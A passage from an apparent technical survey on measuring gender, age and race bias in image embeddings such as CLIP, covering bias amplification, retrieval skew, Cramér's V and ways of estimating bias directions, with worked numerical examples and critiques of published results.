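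| Training images | Dataset leakage | Dataset leakage at the model's accuracy | Model leakage | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, as collected | 67.72 | 60.53 | 70.46 | 9.93 |
| COCO, balanced | 53.15 | 52.85 | 63.22 | 10.37 |
| imSitu, as collected | 68.26 | 56.46 | 76.93 | 20.47 |
| imSitu, balanced | 53.99 | 53.20 | 74.83 | 21.63 |

In the balanced versions, where each label occurs about equally often with men and with women, the true labels are almost no help in predicting gender, yet amplification is slightly higher. Wang, Zhao and colleagues balanced the COCO training set by removing images, which left 6,156 of 22,826, and the model's F1 score fell from 53.75 to 42.89.

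Wang, Zhao and colleagues blame unlabelled content, like the children in the cooking scenes, since COCO labels only 80 kinds of object. Several experiments confirm that unlabelled cues to gender exist. When Wang, Zhao and colleagues blacked out the boxes around people in the original COCO images, amplification fell only to 5.29. Smith, Farinha and colleagues (2023), in *Balancing the Picture*, trained a network to predict gender from COCO images with the people blacked out. Given one image of a man and one of a woman, it ranked them correctly 63.4% of the time, compared with 71.9% when the people were visible. Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, trained a vision transformer to predict gender on a balanced part of COCO and gradually covered more of the person. In the example they show, the network came to rely on skis and ski poles, which were not among the objects they had balanced.

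However, unlabelled cues may not explain the whole 10 or 20 points. The attackers that measure dataset leakage receive yes-or-no labels, while those that measure model leakage receive the model's raw scores, which contain much more detail. If a model gives "cooking" a score of 0.9 for every woman who cooks and 0.8 for every man who does, it labels all of them correctly, but an attacker can use the scores to tell every woman from every man. Giving the model's attacker only yes-or-no predictions as well would show how much of the amplification affects the final labels.

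The exact amount of amplification is also uncertain, because results vary between studies. Tokas and colleagues computed the same measure for other networks on balanced versions of COCO and imSitu, and got values close to zero. They used different attackers, and they argue that the measure is sensitive to that choice. Wang, Zhao and colleagues had found it fairly stable on the original COCO data, where attackers with one, two and four layers scored 68.8%, about 71% and 70.5%.

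Another limitation is that leakage has no direction. It cannot distinguish a model that predicts cooking because it sees a woman from one that predicts a woman because it sees cooking. Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, had criticised an earlier measure for mixing these two cases, and recommended confidence intervals because fairness varies between training runs. Tokas and colleagues keep the directions apart. To measure the influence of gender on activities, they test how well gender predicts the true label ($\Psi_D$) and how well it predicts the model's label ($\Psi_M$), and compute

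$$\frac{\Psi_M-\Psi_D}{\Psi_M+\Psi_D}$$

An increase from 0 to 0.05 gives the maximum value of 1, while an increase from 0.90 to 0.95 gives only 0.03, so the formula gives more weight to new bias in clean data. It still sums the values, so a model that becomes more biased about cooking and less biased about gardening may score near zero. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) points out that even a true zero does not mean the predictions are unbiased, because the model may still reproduce the bias in its data.

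### Measuring search results

Suppose a collection has equal numbers of images of men and women, and a search for "a person is cooking" returns ten images, eight of men and two of women. The simplest measure is Bias@K, which Wang, Liu and Wang define for the top $K$ results as

$$\frac{N_{\text{male}}-N_{\text{female}}}{N_{\text{male}}+N_{\text{female}}}$$

and average over all queries. Here Bias@10 is (8 − 2)/10, or 0.6. A positive value means more men and a negative one more women. Images that show both or neither drop out of the count, and a query with no countable results scores 0. This pulls the average towards zero when $K$ is small, and Wang, Liu and Wang recommend Bias@10 over Bias@1 because it is more stable.

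Retrieval skew compares the results with the collection. Let $p_a$ be group $a$'s share of the collection and $\hat p_a$ its share of the top results. Zhao and colleagues define the skew of a query as

$$\max_a\left|\ln\frac{\hat p_a}{p_a}\right|$$

For men the logarithm is ln(0.8/0.5), or 0.47, and for women, who do worse, it is ln(0.2/0.5), or −0.92. The skew is the larger absolute value, 0.92. Berg and colleagues use MaxSkew, which takes the largest logarithm with its sign kept, so the same search scores 0.47. Skew figures from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same formula. The two formulas differ most when a group is missing from the results. With no women in the top ten, MaxSkew is 0.69 and the version with absolute values is infinite.

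Neither measure accounts for order within the top ten. Berg and colleagues also use NDKL, which compares the group shares with the desired ones after the first result, the first two, the first three and so on, and gives the early comparisons more weight. In the example, NDKL over the ten results is 0.64 if the two women come ninth and tenth, and 0.20 if they come second and fourth. Because it is never negative, NDKL cannot show which group the ranking favours.

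### Measuring classifications

For a classifier, the demographic-parity gap is the difference between groups in how often the model predicts a class, usually averaged over the classes $\mathcal{C}$:

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|}\sum_{c\in\mathcal{C}}\left|P(\hat Y=c\mid a=1)-P(\hat Y=c\mid a=0)\right|$$

The gap between how often a classifier assigns an occupation to women and to men can be measured without occupation labels, but it also includes real differences between the groups. If 60% of the women and 20% of the men in a dataset are nurses, a perfect classifier has a gap of 40 percentage points for that class.

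Zhao and colleagues give this formula but appear to have measured differences in recall, the share of people in an occupation whom the model identifies correctly. They report average gaps of 11 to 12 points over FACET's 52 occupations. Under the formula, the average would have to be less than 4 points, because each group's predictions add up to 100% and the differences over all classes can total at most 200 points. Their description of the gap as a disparity in "per-class recall" fits the reported numbers better, so these figures belong to the within-label aim.

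Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the group where it is least accurate. It shows poor results that a good average can hide, but the worst group is often also the smallest, which makes its accuracy hard to estimate. In the audit by Yasser and colleagues, CLIP recognised 89.3% of the young guards, 69.1% of the middle-aged ones and 44.8% of the older ones. There were only 29 older guards, so the true figure for them could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 62%.

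Cramér's V covers mistakes as well as correct answers. For all the people in one occupation, the auditor makes a table with a row for each group and a column for each predicted class. If $O$ is the number of people in a cell and $E$ is the number expected if group made no difference, then

$$\chi^2=\sum\frac{(O-E)^2}{E},\qquad V=\sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{N\,(\min(G,K)-1)}}$$

where $N$ is the number of people, $G$ the number of groups and $K$ the number of predicted classes. V runs from 0, when both groups get the same mix of predictions, to 1. Suppose a model labels 60 of 100 male doctors as doctors and the other 40 as nurses, and does the reverse for 100 female doctors. Every expected count is 50, so $\chi^2$ is 8 and V is 0.2. With a tenth as many people V would still be 0.2, but $\chi^2$ would fall to 0.8, which could easily be chance. This is why auditors report a significance test along with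 V.

Yasser and colleagues required at least 20 images per group and corrected for running 42 tests. They found significant gender differences in 19 occupations and age differences in 7. V for gender was highest for nurses (0.450) and doctors (0.399), the two occupations CLIP is best known for confusing. Some of these differences are less troubling. CLIP recognised 82.4% of the male ballplayers and 33.3% of the female ones, but it labelled 30% of the women as tennis players, who also play a ball sport.

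They also give overall values of 0.381 for gender and 0.224 for age. These are too high to be averages of the significant occupations, since only nurses and doctors exceed 0.3 for gender. If they come from a single table of all the images, they also reflect the different occupations of men and women in FACET, so an unbiased model would not score zero.

### Audits of image search

Wang, Liu and Wang searched for images using captions from COCO and Flickr30K, with words such as "man" replaced by "person". SCAN, a search model trained on these datasets, had the worst result, a Bias@10 of 0.396 on Flickr30K, which means nearly 70% of the results showing a single gender showed men. CLIP scored 0.359 on Flickr30K (68% men) and 0.265 on a test set of 1,000 COCO images (63% men).

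These figures show that the results were unequal, but not that the models made them so. Smith and colleagues counted more than twice as many male as female images in COCO's validation set, and compared CLIP with two rankings that cannot have learned any stereotype. One was random, and the other matched words in the neutral captions. They also repeated the test with equal numbers of male and female images:

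| Ranking | Bias@10, original | Bias@10, balanced | MaxSkew@25, original | MaxSkew@25, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Word matching | 0.24 | −0.08 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| CLIP | 0.23 | −0.06 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

By Bias@10, CLIP was less biased than a random ranking on the original images and close to neutral on the balanced ones. However, its MaxSkew stays well above that of a random ranking even on balanced images, because individual queries lean strongly towards men or women. These leanings cancel out when Bias@10 is averaged across queries. Even a random ranking has a MaxSkew above zero, since 25 images rarely match the makeup of the collection exactly, so a skew figure is hard to interpret without a random ranking for comparison.

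Word matching does about as badly as CLIP, which suggests that much of the skew comes from what men and women are doing in COCO's pictures. Men are over-represented in sports scenes and women in kitchens. To remove this influence, Smith and colleagues used an image editor to make a male and a female version of each of 3,973 photographs without changing the background. CLIP's MaxSkew@25 fell from 0.27 to 0.23. They largely attribute the measured bias to backgrounds, but the drop seems too small for that. Because a photograph's two versions have the same background, most of the remaining difference between them must come from the edited person, including any stereotyped clothing the editor added.

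Newer audits still find skewed results, though they mostly test CLIP and its close relatives. Zhao and colleagues measured skew over the top 100 Flickr30K results and found an average of 0.17 for CLIP ViT-B/32 and 0.24 for XVLM, another image–text model. A skew of 0.17 means that a group appears about 16% less often, or 19% more often, than expected from its share of the collection. The standard deviations over ten runs were 0.10 and 0.14, so the difference between the two models could be noise.

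In the audit by Berg and colleagues, CLIP had a MaxSkew of 0.549 for race and 0.233 for gender on searches of FairFace with queries about character, such as "a photo of a smart person". The two scores are on different scales, so they cannot be compared directly. A group that makes up half the collection can at most double its share, which limits MaxSkew to 0.69, while one of seven equal groups can reach 1.95.

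The measures differ in what they test and in the labels they need:

| Measure | Question it answers | Labels needed | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Does a weighted sum reveal the attribute? | Attribute | Misses nonlinear patterns; does not show use or harm |
| Nonlinear probe | Can a more flexible classifier recover it? | Attribute | Failure may only mean that the probe was too weak |
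| Bias amplification | Do predictions reveal more than equally accurate labels would? | Attribute and task | Depends on the attacker; zero can hide a biased dataset |
| Bias@K | Do results show more men or more women? | Attribute, for results | Ignores the collection; opposite biases cancel out |
| Retrieval skew | Do results differ from the collection? | Attribute, for the whole collection | Formulas differ; random rankings do not score zero |
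| Demographic-parity gap | Does the model predict a class equally often for each group? | Attribute | Penalises correct answers when groups really differ |
| Worst-group accuracy | How well does the model work for the group it serves worst? | Attribute and task | Unreliable for small groups |
| Cramér's V | Do people with the same occupation get different predictions by group? | Attribute and task | Has no direction; counts minor confusions too |

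## Estimating the bias direction

A successful probe shows that embeddings contain information about gender. To find the most biased images or to edit the embeddings, a practitioner also needs a bias direction $b$, a unit vector along which photographs of men and women differ. The dot product $b\cdot v$ gives an image with embedding $v$ a gender score. There are several ways to estimate $b$, and they can produce very different directions from the same photographs.

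An invented sample of eight photographs illustrates how much estimates of the bias direction can differ. The first coordinate of each embedding represents gender (man +1, woman −1) and the second represents occupation (doctor +1, nurse −1), so the correct gender direction is (1, 0).

| Person | Embedding | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Male doctor | (1, 1) | 3 |
| Male nurse | (1, −1) | 1 |
| Female doctor | (−1, 1) | 1 |
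| Female nurse | (−1, −1) | 3 |

### The difference between group means

The simplest estimator averages the embeddings of each group, subtracts one average from the other, and scales the result to length 1:

$$b=\frac{\mu_{\text{men}}-\mu_{\text{women}}}{\|\mu_{\text{men}}-\mu_{\text{women}}\|}$$

In the example, the men average (1, 0.5) and the women (−1, −0.5). The difference is (2, 1), or (0.89, 0.45) when scaled to unit length. This direction is tilted 27 degrees from the gender axis towards the occupation axis. As a result, a male doctor gets a gender score of 1.34 and a male nurse only 0.45, although they are equally male.

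The estimator assumes that the two groups have the same average content apart from the protected attribute. That assumption fails here because 75% of the men and 25% of the women are doctors. The tangent of the tilt is the difference between those shares, 0.5, so the tilt would stay at 27 degrees even with a million photographs in the same proportions. Collections like COCO, where men appear more often in sports scenes and women in kitchens, have this problem throughout.

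### Comparing like with like

The remedy is to compare men and women who have the same occupation. Subtracting the female embedding from the male one gives (2, 0) for both doctors and nurses, so the estimated bias direction is the unit vector (1, 0). However, if each photograph can be used only once, the sample yields one pair of doctors and one pair of nurses, and half the photographs go unused.

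Thong and Snoek (2021), in *Feature and Label Embedding Spaces Matter in Addressing Image Classifier Bias*, match groups instead of single photographs. For each class $y$ they average the embeddings of each group into a prototype, then take the difference:

$$\delta_y=\mu_y^{\text{men}}-\mu_y^{\text{women}}$$

Their bias direction is the first principal component of these differences, the direction along which they vary most. In the example, it is again (1, 0). All eight photographs contribute, although the prototype for female doctors is a single picture.

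Standard software for principal components first subtracts the average, which removes what the classes share, and that is what a practitioner wants to find here. Both differences in the example are (2, 0), so subtracting their average would leave two zero vectors and no direction. It is safer to skip the subtraction or to average the $\delta_y$.

Thong and Snoek demonstrated the bias direction on CIFAR-10S, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles in which the "protected attribute" is whether a picture is in colour or grey. One component explained much more variation than the others, but none stood out when they used random differences. Losing colour is a more uniform change than the difference between men and women, so a single component may explain less in photographs of people. The method also needs task labels, and neither FairFace nor UTKFace has labels for occupation.

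Image generators can supply pairs without such labels. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BioPro*, used synthetic pictures of 5,000 men and 5,000 women, generated in pairs that are alike in everything except gender. They put the differences between the paired vectors into a matrix $D$ and computed its singular value decomposition:

$$D=U\Sigma V^\top$$

The columns of $U$ are perpendicular directions, in order of how much of the differences they account for, and the first $k$ of them span the gender subspace. (The vectors came from inside a captioning model and combined the image with a prompt, but the procedure works for any embedding.)

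Matching keeps an attribute out of the gender direction only if both sides of the pairs share it. If the men in a collection are older than the women in the same occupation, a direction estimated from pairs matched on occupation will still include age. Similarly, if an image generator gives every woman long hair and every man a tie, the direction will include hair length and ties. Whether it should include them depends on the purpose. Someone who wants a search for "tie" to keep working after the direction is removed would also match on clothing.

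### Random pairs and the 2022 method

Visual hard debias, the method that Wang, Ma and colleagues adapted from word vectors, starts from pairs of photographs. Each pair $V_i$ contains, say, a man and a woman. The method subtracts the pair's mean $u_i$ from both embeddings and adds up

$$C=\sum_i\sum_{v\in V_i}\frac{(v-u_i)(v-u_i)^\top}{|V_i|}$$

The first eigenvector of $C$ is the bias direction. Since each image lies half the difference $d_i$ away from the mean of its pair, $C$ equals $\frac14\sum_i d_i d_i^\top$. The bias direction is therefore the direction along which the sum of squared differences within pairs is largest.

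This works for "he" and "she", which differ in little besides gender. Wang, Ma and colleagues selected their celebrity photographs at random from IMDB-WIKI, so the two photographs in a pair can also differ in age, pose, lighting and other ways.

The eight photographs allow 16 pairs of a man and a woman. Nine of them put a male doctor with a female nurse, with a difference of (2, 2). One puts a male nurse with a female doctor, with a difference of (2, −2), and the other six match on occupation. The average of $d_i d_i^\top$ is

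$$\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\2&2.5\end{pmatrix}$$

and its first eigenvector is (0.82, 0.57), a tilt of 35 degrees. That is worse than the plain difference of means, because opposite differences in occupation partly cancel in an average but add up when squared.

Lighting can distort the first eigenvector more. Suppose a third coordinate is +2 for bright photographs and −2 for dark ones, with lighting assigned at random. The average squared difference in lighting is 8, against 5.4 along the direction just found, so the first eigenvector now lies entirely along the lighting coordinate. The difference of means would hardly change in a large sample, because bright and dark photographs average out in both groups.

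A simple check is to run the same procedure on pairs of men, whose differences include lighting and pose but not gender. If the leading direction is much the same as for mixed pairs, and accounts for as much of the differences, it is not a gender direction.

Wang, Ma and colleagues add another step, projection debias, which computes the first principal component separately for women, men, young people and old people, and removes all four. This step has a more basic flaw, because a component computed from men alone describes how men differ from one another. In the example, every man has a gender coordinate of 1, so only occupation varies and the component is (0, 1). Removing it would delete the difference between doctors and nurses and leave gender untouched. If the average is not subtracted first, the component is (0.71, 0.71), which is still 45 degrees away from gender. In real photographs,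 the component could just as well be pose or lighting. The paper's experiments, which cluster the images with the strongest bias scores, do not test what the directions represent.

### Classifiers and Fisher's discriminant

A linear probe already contains a direction, namely its weight vector $w$. The boundary between "man" and "woman" is a flat surface, and $w$, its normal, is perpendicular to it. *IndicFairFace* (2026), which deals with geographical bias in CLIP, trains a logistic regression to separate two sets of embeddings and uses

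$$\hat w=\frac{w}{\|w\|}$$

as the bias direction. Another common choice is a support vector machine, a classifier that leaves the widest possible gap between the groups. In the example it gives exactly (1, 0), since it pays no attention to how many photographs share each position. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, point out the drawback. When the groups are separable, only points on their outer edges determine the normal, so the typical members of each group may have no influence on it. The difference of means uses every point, but a few outliers can pull it off course.

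Haghighatkhah and colleagues also propose replacing each mean with a Tukey median, a point that lies as deep inside the group as possible. After the resulting direction is removed, any linear classifier must make at least $n/(d+1)$ errors, where $n$ is the size of the smaller group and $d$ is the number of dimensions. For 10,000 embeddings per group in CLIP's 512 dimensions, that guarantees only 20 errors. Since the median also takes a lot of computation, they recommend the mean in practice.

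A deeper problem with using a classifier is that training chooses $w$ to predict gender well, which may not give the direction along which the groups differ. Suppose one coordinate equals gender plus lighting, another equals lighting alone, and men and women differ on average only in the first. The best classifier subtracts the second coordinate from the first to cancel the lighting, so its direction is (0.71, −0.71), 45 degrees away from the difference of means. Removing that direction would leave a lot of gender information in the embedding.

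Fisher discriminant analysis looks for the direction that separates the group means most clearly relative to the spread within each group. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *IsoAct*, applied it to CLIP embeddings of FairFace photographs, after mapping the embeddings from the sphere on which they lie to a flat space. For two groups, the solution is

$$w=(S_W+\rho I)^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_0)$$

where $S_W$ is the covariance within groups, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\rho$ is a small positive number. In the example, gender does not vary within a group and occupation has a variance of 1. With $\rho=0.1$ the formula divides the gender difference of 2 by 0.1 and the occupation difference of 1 by 1.1. The result, (20, 0.91), is tilted by less than 3 degrees. Occupation counts for little because it varies so much among men and among women.

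As $\rho$ grows, the direction approaches the difference of means, with its 27-degree tilt, but $\rho$ cannot be zero because the matrix in the example would then have no inverse. $S_W$ is also hard to estimate, since for 512 dimensions it has more than 131,000 distinct entries, and Park and colleagues had 3,500 training photographs. Fisher's method has the same weakness as other classifiers when lighting or pose improves a prediction.

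The estimators compare as follows on the eight photographs:

| Estimator | Direction | Tilt | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of group means | (0.89, 0.45) | 27° | The groups have the same other content on average |
| Pairs matched on occupation | (1, 0) | 0° | Nothing else differs systematically within pairs |
| Class prototypes | (1, 0) | 0° | Task labels exist, and the groups differ similarly in every class |
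| Random pairs, first eigenvector | (0.82, 0.57) | 35° | Gender is the largest difference between two random people |
| First component among men only | (0, 1) | 90° | Never valid for gender, which does not vary among men |
| Support vector machine | (1, 0) | 0° | The photographs at the edges represent their groups |
| Fisher, $\rho=0.1$ | (1.00, 0.05) | 3° | Both groups vary in the same way |

### Directions from text

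With CLIP, a practitioner can estimate a gender direction without photographs by subtracting the embedding of "a photo of a woman" from that of "a photo of a man". Prompts that differ only in gender are easy to write. Lin and colleagues, for example, pair "a photo of a male person who works as a doctor" with the same sentence about a female person. This method does not work for encoders trained on images alone.

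In *CLIP-Lite*, Shrivastava, Selvaraju and colleagues (2021) argue that gender is easier to express in language than through examples, and that collecting pictures to represent it is problematic. They put word pairs into templates to get sentences such as "I am a boy." and "I am a girl.", computed the principal components, and removed them from image embeddings. Before the removal, sentences about men had an average alignment score of 0.085 with pictures of men and 0.057 with pictures of women. Afterwards the scores were 0.069 and 0.067. This shows that removing a direction estimated from text can affect image embeddings. However, the test sentences came from the same set used to compute the components, so the result is little evidence about visual cues that those sentences do not capture.

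Some methods use the prompts themselves instead of their difference. *SANER* (2024) describes one in which the embeddings of "A photo of a woman" and "A photo of a man" form the columns of a matrix $U$, and everything they span counts as bias. The part of an embedding $v$ inside that space is

$$U(U^\top U)^{-1}U^\top v$$

This also captures what the prompts have in common. If the prompts are $p+g$ and $p-g$, where $g$ is gender and $p$ is the shared part, the space contains both $g$ and $p$. Here $p$ is roughly "a photo of a person", which a search may need. For text, *Wring Out the Bias* (Gerych, Parent et al., 2026) keeps most of $p$ out of the space by subtracting neutral prompts, such as "a photo of a person", from the prompts for each group. For images, it uses the average embedding of each group directly, so the space also contains the average face.

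The choice of prompts introduces error too. *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* (2023) corrects for it with pairs of prompts that should mean the same once the unwanted attribute is gone, such as "a photo of a doctor" with different genders added. The method measures how much the pairs vary along each direction and multiplies that component by

$$\frac{1}{1+\lambda\sigma^2}$$

where $\sigma$ measures the variation and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. If $\lambda\sigma^2$ is 9, a tenth of the component remains. A direction along which the pairs hardly vary stays almost as it was.

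For age, text directions are less accurate than directions fitted to images. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *On the rankability of visual embeddings*, tested how well a direction sorts faces from youngest to oldest, using a rank correlation that is 1 for perfect order and about 0 for random order. On Adience, a collection of faces in eight age groups, the best difference between two prompt embeddings scored 0.78 for CLIP encoders, while a direction fitted to labelled photographs scored 0.92. On UTKFace the scores were 0.60 and 0.82. The text scores came from a search over 100 pairs of prompts, so a practitioner who writes one pair may well do worse. Gerych and colleagues also found that image directions work better for debiasing.

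### Several groups and continuous age

One difference between means is not enough for more than two groups, because the means of $C$ groups can differ along up to $C-1$ directions. That is six for FairFace's seven racial categories and eight for its nine age bins. Fisher's method also finds at most $C-1$ directions. *Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating* (2026) builds its subspace from one prompt per group, of the form "a photo of a {attribute class} person", or from five UTKFace photographs per group.

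Age has an order that bins ignore. Comparing only the young with the old discards everyone in between, and treating nine bins as unrelated categories discards the fact that 30–39 lies between 20–29 and 40–49. Regression uses the order by choosing $w$ and a constant $c$ to minimise

$$\sum_i (w\cdot v_i+c-\text{age}_i)^2$$

and taking $w/\|w\|$ as the age direction. This assumes that growing up and growing old move an embedding the same way, even though a child's face changes shape and an older adult's face gains wrinkles.

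The assumption that age varies along a straight line works surprisingly well for sorting images by age. Averaged over seven encoders, Sonthalia and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.77 on UTKFace and 0.86 on Adience. A small neural network, which could also fit a curve, reached only 0.78 and 0.88. Encoders with random weights scored 0.20 and 0.27, so most of the signal comes from training.

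Estimating the age direction may not require exact ages. Sonthalia and colleagues also averaged a few of the youngest faces and a few of the oldest, then took the difference between the two averages. With one face at each end, this scored about 0.75 on Adience, while regression on equally few labelled faces scored close to zero. Regression matched this score at around 1,000 faces. These scores measure how well a direction orders faces by age, so a direction that scores well can still miss much of what reveals their age.

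### One direction or several

Even for two groups, researchers disagree about whether one direction is enough. Zhao and colleagues argue that bias occupies a subspace of more than one dimension. They train a linear classifier, remove its direction from the embeddings, train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat. The accuracy of a newly trained gender probe on FairFace fell from 94.7% to 92.9% after they removed one direction, 67.7% after five and 59.3% after ten.

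Haghighatkhah and colleagues, however, found that removing the difference of means once from word vectors has the same effect as the repeated procedure, which usually needs 10 to 15 rounds. In a test with feminine, masculine and neutral words, where guessing is right a third of the time, a linear classifier scored 34.9% after the repeated procedure and 34.1% after they removed the two directions that separate the three means.

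These findings are compatible. A classifier's direction can lie well away from the difference of means, as in the lighting example, so each round removes only part of the gender signal and the next classifier detects some of the rest. The number of rounds needed therefore depends as much on the estimator as on the embedding. Zhao and colleagues did not compare their subspace with a single difference of means, so their probe results do not establish that gender in CLIP needs ten directions.

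Removing extra directions also has a drawback, because the later rounds of the repeated procedure apparently change the space in ways unrelated to gender. Haghighatkhah and colleagues found that the procedure improved some results on word-similarity and association tests, but they got the same improvements by removing the difference of means and then random directions.

Using several directions can still help, because photographs differ in which gender cues they show, such as a beard, long hair or make-up, and a single average can describe an individual man or woman poorly. With matched pairs, the singular values measure how much each extra direction adds. Lin and colleagues compared images of clearly gendered people with images where gender was unclear, and found that the two sets differed most along the first direction and less along the second.

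### Stability over samples and datasets

A direction estimated from a few photographs is partly luck. Let $\delta$ be the distance between the true group means, $s$ the typical distance of a photograph from its group's mean, and $n$ the number of photographs per group. If the random variation is spread over many dimensions, the cosine between the estimated difference of means and the true one is roughly

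$$\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{\delta^2+2s^2/n}}$$

If $s$ is three times $\delta$, five photographs per group give a cosine of 0.47, which means the estimated direction is 62 degrees off. A hundred per group give 0.92, and a thousand give 0.99. The formula may also explain why two faces worked so well for age. A small child and an elderly person differ much more than two typical age groups do, so the same random variation matters less.

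To check an estimated direction on real data, a practitioner can split the photographs into two halves, estimate a direction from each and compare them. The cosine between the two estimates is roughly the square of each one's cosine with the true difference, so a value of 0.85 implies about 0.92 for each. This check detects random sampling error but not systematic bias in the photographs. If men are more often doctors in both halves, both directions lean towards occupation and can still agree closely.

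Comparing age directions across datasets is a harder test. Sonthalia and colleagues fitted one age direction to UTKFace and another to Adience, and the cosine between them was 0.36, an angle of 69 degrees. That is more than chance, since two random directions in 512 dimensions rarely have a cosine beyond ±0.1, but it is far from a single universal age direction. The UTKFace direction scored 0.55 when it sorted Adience faces, compared with 0.91 for Adience's own direction. The Adience direction scored 0.68 on UTKFace faces, compared with 0.81 for UTKFace's own.

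Sonthalia and colleagues attribute the imbalance to the quality of the datasets. The range of ages is another likely cause, because their version of UTKFace covered only ages 21 to 60, while Adience includes children. The UTKFace age direction had a cosine of 0.22 with a direction for people's attractiveness ratings of unrelated photographs. Picture quality may have varied with age in UTKFace, much as occupation varies with gender in the example.

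Zhao and colleagues found a similar shift for gender in single coordinates. They used a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, to pick the 100 of CLIP's 512 coordinates that best predict gender. The selections for FairFace and FACET shared 40 coordinates, about twice as many as expected by chance. Some of the disagreement may come from the random forest, which can choose differently among coordinates that carry the same information. Comparing the selections from two halves of FairFace would show how much. But FairFace consists of faces, while FACET shows people in whole scenes with clothing and equipment, so a gender direction fitted to one may miss cues that matter in the other. It is therefore better to estimate the direction from photographs like those the system will process, even if that means labelling some of them first.

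## Finding the most biased images and the parts of the encoder behind them

A bias direction is a list of several hundred numbers, and nobody can tell from the numbers whether it represents gender, lighting or neckties. The quickest way to find out is to look at the photographs whose embeddings lie furthest along it. Some researchers also trace the bias to particular parts of the encoder.

### Ranking the images

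The program scores each photograph by the cosine similarity between its embedding and the bias direction, then sorts the photographs by score. The practitioner checks perhaps 100 from each end for recurring backgrounds, clothes or poses. Only the order matters, because a score of zero does not mean neutral unless the program has first subtracted the average embedding. In an encoder whose embeddings bunch together, for example, every photograph might score between 0.05 and 0.15.

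The eight photographs of doctors and nurses show how a poorly estimated direction can make a ranking misleading. If the direction is the difference of means, (0.89, 0.45), the three male doctors score 0.95, the male nurse 0.32, the female doctor −0.32 and the three female nurses −0.95. The extremes then match the stereotype of male doctors and female nurses. With the correct direction, (1, 0), all the men score 0.71 and all the women −0.71. So if the photographs at each end of a ranking share an occupation, the direction may have picked up occupation from the sample used to estimate it.

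It also helps to compare the extremes with random photographs of the same group. If 40 of the 100 most "male" photographs show a tie, that means little without a count from 100 random photographs of men.

Captions can make the search for shared content less subjective. *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation* (2023) extracts keywords from the captions of images that a classifier gets wrong. It tested a classifier for blond hair on CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity photographs. The classifier was right for 86.0% of the blond people but only 38.2% of those who matched the keyword "man". A practitioner could extract keywords in the same way from the captions of images at each end of a ranking.

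Another option is to look at small patches instead of whole images. In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026), the patches most tied to bias on the same hair-colour task showed lips, facial hair, eye make-up and hairlines. Patches can still be ambiguous. One direction seemed to represent blond hair, but many of its patches showed long hair, so it may have captured shape instead of colour.

### Sorting the extremes into two clusters

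Wang, Ma and colleagues tested their debiasing method by clustering the most biased images with k-means. This algorithm places two centres among the embeddings, assigns each embedding to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average of its embeddings, and repeats until nothing changes. The algorithm is not given gender labels, so if its two clusters match the two gender groups, gender must account for much of the variation among these images. The test comes from work on word vectors, where *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019) clustered the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words, and *Double-Hard Debias* (2020) used the top 100, 500 and 1,000.

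The images came from IMDB-WIKI and the embeddings from EfficientNet, an image classification network. Wang, Ma and colleagues picked the images with the highest cosine similarity to the bias direction, clustered them, applied their two debiasing steps and clustered them again. The last column below is an estimate of the score for clusters unrelated to gender or age, assuming that "top 100" means 100 images from each end.

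| Attribute | Images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Random clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Top 100 | 74.3% | 61.0% | 53% |
| Gender | Top 300 | 70.8% | 59.3% | 52% |
| Gender | Top 500 | 64.5% | 53.3% | 51% |
| Age | Top 100 | 67.2% | 60.7% | 53% |
| Age | Top 300 | 62.3% | 53.8% | 52% |
| Age | Top 500 | 59.6% | 52.5% | 51% |

The lowest possible score is 50%, because swapping the names of the two clusters turns a score of 40% into 60%. A random split usually scores slightly higher because it is rarely exactly even. The gender score for the top 100 fell from 24.3 to 11.0 points above 50%, so the method removed a bit more than half of the gender bias this test can detect. For age in the top 100, it removed less than 40%.

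The scores before debiasing are surprisingly low. Wang, Ma and colleagues got 100% when they clustered the 100 most gendered words at each end. The images were also the most extreme available, yet k-means scored only 74.3%, so something other than gender, perhaps pose or lighting, must vary a lot among them. This fits the doubts about directions estimated from random pairs of celebrities. It also means that a score near 50% does not prove that gender is gone, because k-means finds only the largest split. If that split is between bright and dark pictures, k-means will miss gender even where a probe could easily detect it.

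Another problem is that the same direction was used to select the images and then removed from them. Suppose we take the images at the two ends of a random direction, cluster them, and count a cluster as correct when it matches an end. The clusters will match the ends fairly well, because the images were chosen to be far apart along that direction. After the direction is removed, they will match no better than chance. Measuring accuracy against gender labels instead prevents a random direction from producing this effect, but the selected images are still the ones that change most when the direction is removed. A fairer test would estimate the direction on one set of photographs and cluster labelled photographs from another, without choosing extremes.

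The debiasing formula itself could also lower the scores without removing gender. The second step, projection debias, takes the vector $\tilde v$ from the first step and subtracts its projections on the four principal components $u_i$, one per group:

$$\hat v=\tilde v-\sum_{i=1}^{4}(u_i\cdot \tilde v)\,u_i$$

This formula deletes the four components if they are perpendicular to one another. But the largest variation among men and the largest variation among women could easily have the same source, such as lighting. If all four components pointed in the lighting direction, the formula would multiply lighting by 1 − 4 = −3. Lighting would then dominate the clusters, and the accuracy for gender would fall towards 50%.

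### Plotting the images with t-SNE

A plot makes the same comparison visible. t-SNE, the usual method, arranges embeddings on a flat page so that neighbours stay neighbours. For each embedding $x_i$, it first converts distances into the probability that $x_i$ would pick $x_j$ as its neighbour:

$$p_{j|i}=\frac{\exp(-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-\|x_i-x_k\|^2/2\sigma_i^2)}$$

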